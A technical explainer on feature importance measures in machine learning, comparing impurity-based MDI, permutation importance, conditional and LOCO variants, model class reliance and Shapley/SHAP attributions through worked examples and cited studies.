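With entropy as the impurity, this is the information gain of the split. The MDI of feature j in one tree is the sum of

(N(t)/n) · Δ(t)

over all nodes t that split on j, where n is the number of examples in the tree's training sample. The MDI in the forest is the average over its trees. (The usual alternative for forests is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the error rises.)

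If no tree splits on a feature, the forest does not use it and its MDI is zero. But a feature can have a positive MDI without changing any predicted class. Suppose that 1,000 examples reach a node, 70% of them in class 1, and that a split on x2 produces two groups of 500, with 60% and 80% in class 1. The entropy falls from 0.881 bits to an average of (0.971 + 0.722)/2 = 0.846, a gain of about 0.035 bits. If the tree ends there, both leaves predict class 1, and the tree makes 300 errors on these examples with or without the split. The model therefore does not use x2 here if it returns only the class, but does if it returns the probability of class 1, which x2 changes from 0.6 to 0.8, and MDI is the same in both cases.

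MDI can also be zero for a feature that the tree uses. On the XOR data, if a tree splits first on x1, that split does not reduce entropy, and splitting on x2 then reduces it by a full bit. The MDI of x1 is therefore zero, although the tree uses both features equally. In a forest, the order of the splits varies from tree to tree, so an exact zero is unlikely.

When X1 and X2 are exact copies, splitting on either one removes all the uncertainty, so the program has to break the tie. Raskutti and colleagues use this case as a counterexample, because both copies can have a positive MDI even though neither adds information beyond the other. However, the scores describe the model correctly. If half the trees split on each copy, the forest's average output is (x1 + x2)/2, which is model B, and each feature scores half a bit. If the program always picks the first column, the forest is model A, and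 X2 scores zero.

### A theorem for totally randomized trees

The best-known theoretical result on MDI comes from Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (2013). *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) lists its assumptions, which are strong. All the features and the outcome are categorical, each split creates one branch for every value of the feature, and the impurity is entropy. The trees are totally randomized, meaning that the algorithm picks the feature for each split at random instead of searching for a good one. The trees are also fully grown and infinite in number, and the data are unlimited. With p features, the MDI of feature j is then, in the form that *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) gives,

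MDI(j) = Σk [1 / (C(p, k) · (p − k))] · ΣB I(Xj; Y | B).

Here k runs from 0 to p − 1, C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of p, and B runs over all sets of k features that leave out j. The formula averages the information that feature j adds to a set of other features, with every size of set counting equally. For two features it reduces to

MDI(1) = ½ · I(X1; Y) + ½ · I(X1; Y | X2).

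The scores therefore add up to the mutual information between all the features together and the outcome, and a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Totally randomized trees split on irrelevant features, but with unlimited data those splits don't reduce impurity. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that these splits spread a relevant feature's contribution over more branches without changing its total.

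A feature can be relevant even if the forest does not use it. Let Y be a fair coin flip, let X1 = Y, and let X2 agree with Y 90% of the time. A tree that splits on X1 first needs only one split. A tree that splits on X2 first gains 0.531 bits, then splits on X1 and gains the remaining 0.469. Both trees return the value of X1 for every possible input, so the forest does not use X2. Yet if half the trees split on X2 first, its MDI is half of 0.531, or about 0.27 bits. MDI therefore lacks the dummy property even with unlimited data and models that return probabilities.

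The theorem does not cover ordinary forests, which choose the best of several candidate splits. If the algorithm compares both features at the first node, it chooses X1, which reduces entropy by 1 bit, over X2, which reduces it by 0.531 bits. No tree ever splits on X2, so its score falls to zero. Someone searching for relevant features would miss X2 because X1 masks it. But the zero correctly reflects what the forest uses, unlike the score from the totally randomized trees.

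Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, studied numerical outcomes, with variance as the impurity. MDI divides the variance of the output among the features if they are independent and do not interact. Otherwise, Scornet regards variable importance as intrinsically ill-defined.

### Noise features and features with many values

With limited data, splits on irrelevant features do reduce impurity. The algorithm tries every available split and keeps the best, and the best of many useless splits usually fits the training outcomes a little by chance. A binary feature allows one split, an unordered feature with four categories allows 7, and one with 20 categories allows 524,287.

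Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect with 120 examples and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In 1,000 runs in which no feature was related to the outcome, MDI strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. The researchers then made the binary feature informative, so that the probability of one class was 0.3 or 0.7 depending on its value. Its average MDI rose only slightly, not enough to identify it as the informative feature. Part of the problem is that each tree usually learns from examples drawn with replacement, and the repeated examples exaggerate chance associations, especially for features with many categories.

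This is a bias if the aim is to find relevant features, but the forests were using the noise features. When the binary feature was informative, they misclassified 40.3% of new examples, whereas a rule using only that feature would misclassify 30%. Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, which chooses the feature for each split by a significance test and samples without replacement. Its error rate was 33.8%.

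MDI can nevertheless overstate how much a forest relies on noise. Averaging the trees' predictions partly cancels the effects of chance splits, but the impurity decreases from those splits can't cancel when averaged because they are never negative.

Li and colleagues proved a limit on the total MDI of the noise features, for numerical features and under the condition that the noise features are independent of the relevant ones. The expected total is at most

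C · d · log(np) / m,

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, m is the minimum number of examples in a leaf, n is the number of examples, p is the number of features, and C is a constant. Deep trees with small leaves thus leave the most room for noise. In the extreme case, a tree that grows until every leaf is pure divides the entire variance of the outcome among its features, even if all of them are noise.

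MDI can favour continuous features over other types even in large datasets. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, studied trees of limited depth in which every split node contains at least a fixed share of the data. If all the features are noise, the continuous features' share of the total MDI approaches 100% as the data grow. The decreases in impurity themselves shrink towards zero, but programs often rescale the scores to add up to 1, which hides this.

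Relevant features are also affected. Let Y = X + Z + E, where X is continuous, Z is 1 or −1, E is noise, and all three are independent with variance 1. In fully grown trees, X gets two thirds of the MDI and Z gets one third. A path through the tree can split on Z only once, so all later splits are on X and fit the noise.

### Corrections

Li and colleagues trace the bias to MDI evaluating splits on the same examples that the algorithm used to choose them. They show that the MDI of feature j in a tree equals the average of fj(x)·y over the training examples, where y is the outcome and fj(x) is the sum of the changes in the predicted mean at every split on j that x passes through. Their correction, MDI-oob, takes this average over the "out-of-bag" examples, which the tree was not trained on. On those examples, changes that came from fitting noise have no systematic relation to the outcome.

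To test it, they generated 1,000 examples with 50 features that had between 2 and 51 distinct values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values were relevant. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen noise feature, so guessing gives 0.5. With fully grown classification trees, MDI had an AUC of 0.12 and MDI-oob had 0.76. In the regression version, MDI-oob raised the AUC from 0.09 to only 0.52. Simply recalculating the decreases in impurity on out-of-bag examples raised the classification AUC to only 0.18, because those decreases are almost always positive too.

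An older approach adds uninformative artificial features to the data to see how high they score. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) develops a version that is almost as fast as ordinary MDI and does not favour features with many categories. This version had an AUC of 0.56 in Li and colleagues' classification test. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) instead addresses correlation between features. Its method weights the examples separately for each candidate feature before comparing splits in the forest, then calculates a form of MDI from the weighted decreases in impurity.

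Before training, Li and Melikechi add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every categorical value, which gives a binary feature as many possible splits as a continuous one. They call this jittering. They ran simulations with 200 examples and 50 features, half of them binary and ten of them relevant. Jittering raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.94 when the features were independent and their effects linear, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when some features were correlated. They also predicted 18-month survival for 306 bladder cancer patients from 425 features. Cancer stage, a well-established predictor, had a median rank of 36 with ordinary MDI and 1 with jittering. They then added a shuffled copy of each of the 41 features in a chemical dataset. A selection procedure based on MDI picked 14.7 of these useless copies on average, and none after jittering. On 51 datasets, jittering left the forests'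 prediction error essentially unchanged.

These corrections help people find relevant features, but they can mislead people who want to know which features a forest uses. The expected MDI-oob of a noise feature is about zero even if the forest often splits on it. Jittering requires training a new forest, so it cannot explain an existing one. It also does not reduce the importance of noise features to zero. In the example Y = X + Z + E, it makes the shares equal because splits on Z can now fit the noise as well.

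### Measures that describe only the data

Some researchers deliberately leave out the model and ask how information about the outcome is distributed among the features. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries et al., 2023) uses the same averaging as the theorem on totally randomized trees, but with a different measure of dependence. For a set S of features, Dep(Y | S) is the average absolute change in the probabilities of Y when we learn S, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if Y is independent of S and 1 if S determines Y. A feature's score is the average increase in this dependence when we add the feature to a set of the others. If two features are exact copies and each determines Y, they score 1/2 each, as do the two flips in the XOR data.

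Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, object to dividing the score between copies. They argue that if the aim is to explain the data, a feature should keep its importance when someone adds a duplicate. To compute their score, they first remove from the other features everything that depends on the feature of interest, then measure how much that feature adds to what is left. Ideally, each copy would then get the full bit.

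Pries and colleagues prove that their score is zero exactly when adding the feature never increases the dependence. They treat such a feature as contributing no information, but it can still be relevant. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips. When X1 = 1, let the probability that Y = 1 be 0.8 if X2 = 1 and 0.6 if X2 = 0. When X1 = 0, let it be 0.2 if X2 = 1 and 0.4 if X2 = 0. X2 alone is independent of Y. Given X1 = 1, learning X2 changes the probability that Y = 1 from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.6, but its average distance from 1/2 remains 0.2. The same happens when X1 = 0. The score of X2 is therefore zero, although X2 adds 0.035 bits of information about Y given X1, as in the 70/30 split.

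Pries and colleagues also collected 468 existing importance methods and applied 18 tests to them, using 28 small artificial datasets. Their own measure passed all the tests, as expected, since they derived the tests from its proven properties. No other method passed more than 11. Mutual information passed 10, and gain ratio, which divides information gain by the entropy of the feature, passed 11.

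Two of the tests check for zero scores, counting any score of up to 0.01 in size as zero. The first required every uninformative feature to score zero, and 283 methods passed while 184 failed. The second allowed only uninformative features to score zero, and 97 passed while 370 failed. Mutual information must fail the second test because the datasets include XOR. The fixed tolerance makes the results depend partly on the scale of each method's scores. More importantly, the tests define a correct score by the information in the data, while many of the methods explain a trained model. If the Lasso puts all its weight on one of two copies of an informative feature, a score that correctly gives zero to the other copy fails the second test.

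## Permutation measures: shuffling a feature and watching the error

To compute permutation importance, an analyst keeps the trained model fixed, shuffles one feature's values across the examples, and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling can pair values that never occur together in the data. These pairings let the method distinguish models A and B, which agree on every input that does occur, but they are also the main objection to it.

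### The algorithm

Breiman introduced the method for forests in *Random Forests* (2001). After growing each tree, the program shuffles the values of feature j among the tree's out-of-bag examples and runs those examples down the tree. Once all the trees have voted, the score is the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. One of Breiman's datasets used the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue misclassified 4.3% of new cases, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

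The same procedure works for any model f and any loss L. With n examples and a random reordering π, the score of feature j is

(1/n) · Σ L(y_i, f(x_i with its j-th value taken from example π(i))) − (1/n) · Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)).

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a population version called model reliance. They draw two independent examples, a and b, and have the model predict b's outcome from a's value of feature j and b's values of the other features. Model reliance is the expected loss on such pairs divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. To estimate the numerator, they average over all n(n − 1) pairs of different examples, so the result does not depend on a single random shuffle. They also allow a difference instead of a ratio. The examples below use the difference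 because models A and B make no errors, so the ratio would divide by zero.

### Why an unused feature scores exactly zero

If a model does not use feature j, changing the j-th value of an example never changes the model's prediction for that example. Each term in the first sum above therefore equals the corresponding term in the second, and the score is exactly zero. This holds for every shuffle, not just on average, and for any loss and any data, however strongly the feature correlates with the outcome or with other features.

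Permutation importance therefore has the dummy property, which MDI lacks. In the earlier 70/30 split, x2 never changed the predicted class, so its permutation score based on misclassification is zero, even though its MDI was positive.

The proof applies only if we shuffle the inputs of the model we want to explain. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) write the forest score as the average of the individual trees' scores. A feature that appears in no tree then scores zero, but a feature whose effects cancel across the members of an ensemble can score above zero. Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of one fair coin flip, Y = X1, and an ensemble averages two models, x2 and 2·x1 − x2. The average is x1, which is model A. Shuffling X2 never changes the ensemble's output, but it raises each member's squared error by 1/2, so the averaged score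 for X2 is 1/2. Fisher and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling the inputs of the whole model.

### Why a used feature can also score zero

The converse fails. Let Y = X1 and f = x1 + c·x3, where X3 is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's prediction is off by c·x3 on every example, so the mean squared error is c². Shuffling X3 moves the same errors to different examples and leaves their mean square at c². The score of X3 is zero whether c is 0.1 or 100. (If Y also contained noise, the score would vary from shuffle to shuffle, but it would still be zero in expectation.)

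Measuring the change in the prediction solves this problem. If X3′ is an independent draw of X3, the mean squared change is

E[(c·X3 − c·X3′)²] = 2c².

This version needs no outcomes, and it has the dummy property for the same reason as before. It also satisfies the converse for inputs that shuffling can produce. It would still miss a model's reliance on age if the model responds only to ages above 130, because shuffling real ages never produces an age that high. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two versions agree for squared error if the model predicts perfectly, so shuffling can hide reliance in this way only if the model makes errors.

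### Training data, new data and negative scores

The score also depends on whether it is computed on training data or new data. In the earlier example of least squares with 100 training examples, an irrelevant feature typically got a weight w of about 0.1 because it happened to match some of the noise. On the training data, this match lowers the mean squared error by w². Shuffling destroys the match, and the feature then adds w² to the error, so the score is 2w², or about 0.02. On new data, the feature adds w² to the error both before and after shuffling, so its score averages zero.

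More generally, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the expected training score of any feature in a least squares model is 2w² times the feature's variance, where w is its weight. This equals the mean squared change in the prediction when the feature is shuffled, so for these models the training score measures how much the model relies on the feature. The score on new data measures whether that reliance helps. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the software library scikit-learn, presents the option of using unseen data as an advantage over MDI, which can give high importance to features that do not help predict unseen data. That is an advantage for finding predictive features, but not for finding which features the model uses, since its weight on the irrelevant feature is the same on new data as on training data.

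On new data, the score of such a feature varies around zero and is often negative. Scores can also be negative for a systematic reason, as in Fisher and colleagues' example of a model that treats a feature as positively related to the outcome when the relationship is negative. If Y = −X1, f = x1 and X1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is 4 before shuffling and 2 afterwards, so the score is −2.

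Spurious features can produce the same result. The classifier with weights (0.1, 0.3), trained on inputs of the form (y, 3y), misclassifies everything when the association between x2 and y reverses. If the two classes are equally common, shuffling x2 restores its training value of 3y in half the cases, and the error rate falls from 100% to 50%. x2 therefore scores −0.5, although the model relies on it more than on x1. An analyst who treats negative scores as zeros would discard proof that the model uses x2.

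### Two copies of the same feature

Let X1 now be standard normal, with X2 = X1 and Y = X1. Shuffling X1 in model A gives a mean squared error of E[(X1 − X1′)²] = 2, while shuffling X2 changes nothing. In model B, shuffling either feature changes the prediction by half as much, so each feature's score is 2/4 = 1/2. A model with weights (1 − w, w) has scores 2(1 − w)² and 2w², so the scores for 3·x1 − 2·x2 are 18 and 8. Shuffling both features together, in the same order, gives 2 for all of these models, so the separate scores need not add up to the joint one.

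Breiman noticed that two identical features get the same score in a forest, as in model B, although neither adds information once the forest has the other. In another diabetes dataset, feature 2 had the highest score and feature 8 the second highest. A forest that used only feature 2 misclassified 29.7% of new cases. Adding feature 8 lowered this to 29.4%, whereas adding feature 6 instead, which had a lower score than feature 8, lowered it to 26.4%.

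Researchers who want redundant features to score low can instead use conditional permutation or LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). Conditional permutation replaces the feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given the other features. LOCO removes the feature from the data, trains a new model and records how much the error rises. The scores for the two copies are as follows.

| Measure | X1 in model A | X2 in model A | X1 in model B | X2 in model B |
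|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional permutation gives zero because X1 has only one possible value once we know X2, so the replacement always equals the original. LOCO gives zero because the new model can use the remaining copy, which predicts the outcome perfectly.

Plain shuffling gives only one zero, to X2 in model A. Because model A makes no errors, this zero means that shuffling X2 left the predictions unchanged. A conditional zero means that the error did not rise when the feature varied within the range that the other features allow. Here that range is a single point, so even X1 scores zero in model A, although the model's output is x1. Conditional permutation has the dummy property, because the proof above covers any replacement values, but a zero score does not imply that the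 model ignores the feature.

A LOCO score of zero means that the training method can do equally well without the feature. It is not evidence about the existing model. Fisher and colleagues call what LOCO measures "algorithm reliance" and point out that comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. LOCO also lacks the dummy property. Two training runs of a neural network can end with different errors, so the score can be nonzero for a feature that the original network does not use. The score can also be negative for the only feature that a network uses. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a linear feature that was 95% predictive, and networks trained without it did better.

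### Impossible inputs

Model B's scores of 1/2 come entirely from inputs such as (2, −1), which never occur. Hooker and Mentch object to basing importance on such inputs. If a model's features include gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men about as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates.

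To test the effect, they generated 2,000 examples with ten features between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with weights of 1 for X1 to X5, 0 for X6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for X7 to X10. When the features were independent, permutation scores ranked them by weight in random forests, neural networks and linear models. When X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9, the scores from the forests and networks ranked these two above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9, whose weight is 1.2. The ranking stayed correct in the linear models. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software. The scores of X1 and X2 rose in their forest but stayed close to the values for independent features in their neural network, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

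A simpler experiment explains the forest's behaviour. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 examples where Y was X1 plus noise and X2 was a redundant feature correlated 0.9 with X1. The data form a narrow diagonal band, where predictions depend almost entirely on x1. In the empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, a tree has to use a leaf that extends from one end of the band or the other, so some trees predict a high outcome and others a low one. The forest's average there depends on both features, and shuffling X2 moves many points into the empty corners. Neural networks have a different problem, which is that their predictions away from the data vary widely from one training run to the next.

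The effect can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, which contain 506 entries and 13 features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, the highest score of any feature. Always predicting the average house value would give a total error of only about 84. With a conditional method, the feature's score fell to 0.72. Their random forest was barely affected.

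These experiments evaluate the scores against the process that generated the data, but the scores are not false as descriptions of the trained models. The forest in the simpler experiment does use X2, because X2 could not have a nonzero score unless the forest's predictions changed with x2. A letter to the editor, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, likewise calls high scores for merely correlated features "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance. The size of the scores is harder to defend. A value of 220 correctly shows that the housing model would make wild predictions for impossible houses, but someone who will apply the model only to real houses could easily misread it.

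### Conditional permutation in practice

Conditional methods are meant to keep the inputs realistic. To score feature j in a tree, Strobl and colleagues take the other features that correlate with it, divide the data into cells at every cutpoint the tree has for those features, and shuffle feature j only within each cell. They tested this on an outcome that depended on six of twelve features, with correlations of 0.9 among the first four. Plain shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features compared with their true weights. The conditional scores were closer to the true weights but still somewhat too high for correlated features with small or zero weights. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) later turned one of the method's thresholds into a setting that moves the score closer to plain shuffling or further from it.

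Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, use conditional permutation, which works with any model. They predict feature j from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors across examples, and add them back to the predictions. In simulations with correlated features, tests based on plain shuffling marked more than the intended 5% of uninformative features as important, while the conditional tests stayed at 5%. The two methods ranked the features about equally well. When they predicted the age of volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, conditional permutation rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that plain shuffling had selected. They acknowledge that the correct selection is unknown.

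A score they count as a false positive can correctly indicate that the model uses a feature. Suppose that Y = X1, that X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and that the model is f = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2. The mean squared error is 0.004. Plain shuffling of X2 raises it to 0.02, which gives a score of 0.016 however much test data we have. Conditional permutation leaves the error at 0.004, so X2 scores zero even though the model uses it. This zero reflects the fact that X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known. Whenever a feature is redundant in this way and the conditional draws are accurate, the replacement values have the same joint distribution with Y and the other features as the original values, so the expected error stays the same however heavily the model relies on the feature.

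Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, treat this as a strength because they want to learn about the data. They prove that the score of such a feature approaches zero if either the conditional draws are accurate or the model stops depending on the feature as the training data grow. LOCO lacks this protection because the errors of its two models must cancel. The researchers also adapt conditional permutation to estimate the same quantity as LOCO without retraining the main model for each feature. A fixed ridge penalty, for example, spreads weight onto redundant features however much data there are, although the researchers consider it natural to expect a model to stop depending on uninformative features.

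Conditional draws can also be inaccurate. Adding shuffled errors back works if each feature equals a function of the others plus independent noise, which is not true of a binary feature. If the predicted value is 0.3 and the shuffled error is 0.8, the replacement is 1.1, another impossible input. Borgonovo and colleagues keep replacements within the observed range by converting each feature to a normal distribution and converting it back afterwards. They prove that this works if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that Gaussian methods often perform poorly in practice because the correlations are hard to estimate. On the Boston Housing data, a second conditional method, also exact in theory under the copula assumption, gave a score of 54 where the first gave 0.72.

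Even perfect conditional draws change what the score measures. In a linear model, the plain score is 2w² times the variance of the feature, while the conditional score is 2w² times the variance that remains once the other features are known. For X1 in Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct conditional score falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation between X1 and X2 rises from 0 to 0.9. That puts X1 below X7, which has a score of about 0.04 but only half the weight of X1. Borgonovo and colleagues call these values the ground truth, but the values measure what each feature adds to the others, so they give the wrong ranking to someone who wants to know how strongly the output responds to X1.

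Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this effect "correlation distortion" and try to remove it from LOCO. One of their corrections calculates the score LOCO would give if the feature were independent of the others, then divides it by the feature's variance. Calculating that score requires estimates for combinations of values that are rare or absent in the data, which can introduce large errors. Borgonovo and colleagues show that, for squared error and a perfect model, the plain shuffling score is twice the corrected score before the division, so this correction leads back to plain shuffling and its impossible inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead recommend dividing LOCO by the variance the feature has left once the other features are known, which would be zero divided by zero for exact copies.

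### Model class reliance

Models A and B are equally accurate but rely on X2 to different degrees, so neither model's score shows how much an accurate model has to rely on it. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate a range of scores. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. Their Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set.

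For the standard normal copies, every model (1 − w)·x1 + w·x2 with w between 0 and 1 predicts perfectly, so all of these models are in the set even with ε = 0. Their scores for X2 range from 0 in model A to 2 in the model that uses only X2, and the range for X1 is the same. An accurate model can therefore work without either feature or rely on it completely. Analysts can drop a feature with little loss of accuracy if the top of its range is low. If the bottom is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on that feature.

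Since the range is computed from changes in error, it can still fail to show that a model uses a feature. With Y = X1 and an independent noise feature X3, every model x1 + c·x3 with c² ≤ ε is in the Rashomon set of model A. The score of X3 is zero in all of these models, although all of them except the one with c = 0 use it. The range is also hard to compute for complex models, and Fisher and colleagues call computing it for neural networks an open problem.

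The method can be applied to models that outsiders cannot inspect, such as COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues had COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the model. They looked for models that could predict those scores well, then calculated how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS.

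## Shapley-style measures: how the result depends on the way features are removed

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values while the model still has all the other features. A feature's contribution can depend on which others are present, so Shapley-style measures average it over every selection of the other features. This requires a rule for computing the model's output when some features are missing. Some rules give every unused feature a score of zero, while others can give unused features large scores.

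### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. A value function v gives the payoff v(S) that a group of players S, called a coalition, would earn on its own. Player j's contribution to S is the change in payoff when j joins, v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). This contribution depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over all the orders in which the players could join.

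*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a small decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, let v(S) be the average prediction for people who share the symptoms in S. Then v is 20 if we know neither symptom, 40 if we know one and 80 if we know both. If the fever is added first, it contributes 20 and the cough contributes 40. In the other order these numbers swap, so each symptom's average contribution is 30. When the researchers asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, an equal split was the most popular answer.

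With n players, the Shapley value of player j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. For two players the formula reduces to

φ(1) = ½ · (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ · (v({1, 2}) − v({2})).

The theorem on totally randomized trees uses the same weights. In that theorem, the MDI of a feature is its Shapley value in the game where v(S) is the mutual information between the features in S and the outcome.

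The Shapley value is the only division of the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all players) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Null player: a player who never changes the value of a coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

All four axioms are about the value function v, not the model. Although the null-player axiom resembles the dummy property, it guarantees a score of zero to an unused feature only if the feature also has no effect on v.

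### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. The players are the features, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the values of the features in S. By efficiency, the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

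Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness theorem based on three properties. Local accuracy is their version of efficiency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when a change to the model leaves the feature's contribution to every coalition at least as large as before. Missingness requires a score of zero for a feature that is absent from the input being explained. A later paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), restates missingness as the null-player axiom. Neither version requires a zero for features that the model does not use.

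Sundararajan and Najmi found a gap in the theorem. A method that adds features in one fixed order and credits each with its contribution has all three properties but differs from the Shapley value. Ruling it out requires the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant. Even with symmetry, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out a more serious limitation, which is that the theorem assumes a fixed value function and does not determine which one to choose.

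### Three value functions

Let x be the input we want to explain, and let x_S be its values for the features in S. There are three common ways to fill in values for the other features.

- A fixed baseline replaces the missing features with the values of one reference input b, such as a typical loan applicant: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).
- Marginal removal replaces them with values drawn from the population without regard to x_S, and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
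- Conditional removal draws them from cases that match x on the features in S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

A fixed baseline and marginal removal both have the dummy property, meaning that they give every unused feature a score of zero, whatever the distribution of the data. With a fixed baseline, v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S) are the model's outputs for two inputs that differ only in feature j, which has its actual value in one and its baseline value in the other. If the model does not use feature j, these outputs are equal for every S, so j is a null player and scores zero. Marginal removal averages the difference between the outputs over many baselines, and since the difference is zero for each baseline, the average is also zero.

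With conditional removal, knowing the value of feature j can change the distribution of the features that are still missing. If j is correlated with a feature the model uses, v(S ∪ {j}) can differ from v(S) even though the model's output does not depend on j. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional removal coincide when the features are independent, so this problem arises only with dependent features.

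All three can still give zero to a feature the model uses. For instance, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender could choose a baseline with the rejected applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. Age then scores zero however much the model relies on it. A feature can also score zero because its positive and negative contributions to a single prediction cancel.

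### The two copies

Janzing and colleagues show how this choice changes the result using model A, f = x1. X1 and X2 are copies of one fair coin flip. The input is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 1/2. The two value functions are as follows.

| Known features | v with conditional removal | v with marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1/2 |
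| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional and marginal removal give different expected outputs only when X2 is the one known feature. Conditional removal uses the fact that X1 must be 1 if X2 is 1, so the expected output is 1. Marginal removal draws X1 without regard to X2, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

With conditional removal, the scores are

φ(1) = ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/4,
φ(2) = ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/4.

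With marginal removal, they are

φ(1) = ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − ½) = 1/2,
φ(2) = ½ · (½ − ½) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.

Conditional removal thus gives the unused feature, X2, half the credit. This is consistent with the null-player axiom because X2 is not a null player in the conditional game. Adding X2 first raises the value from 1/2 to 1.

For model B, where f = (x1 + x2)/2, both methods give each feature 1/4. Only marginal removal distinguishes the two models, because it also evaluates them on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

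At the input (0, 0), the conditional score of X2 in model A is −1/4. The scores therefore average to zero over the population, but analysts who want a global ranking usually average the absolute values, which gives X2 a score of 1/4.

Conditional scores also depend on which unused features are in the dataset. If we delete the column for X2, model A still makes the same predictions, but the score of X1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If we instead add eight more unused copies of X1, for ten columns in all, its score falls to 1/20, because X1 gets credit only when it comes first, which happens in one-tenth of the orderings. Conditional expectations are linear in the model, so the scores are too as long as the list of features stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi present a similar example as a violation of linearity, but the list of features changes in their example.

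### Partial correlation

The features need not be exact copies. Let f = b·x1, and let X1 and X2 be standard normal with correlation r. At the input (1, 1), knowing only that X2 = 1 makes the expected value of X1 equal to r. With conditional removal, v is therefore 0 for no features, b for X1, r·b for X2 and b for both. The unused feature gets

φ(2) = ½ · (r·b − 0) + ½ · (b − b) = r·b/2,

and X1 gets the remaining b − r·b/2. If r = 0.8, X2 gets 40% of the credit. If r is negative, the unused feature appears to push the prediction in the opposite direction.

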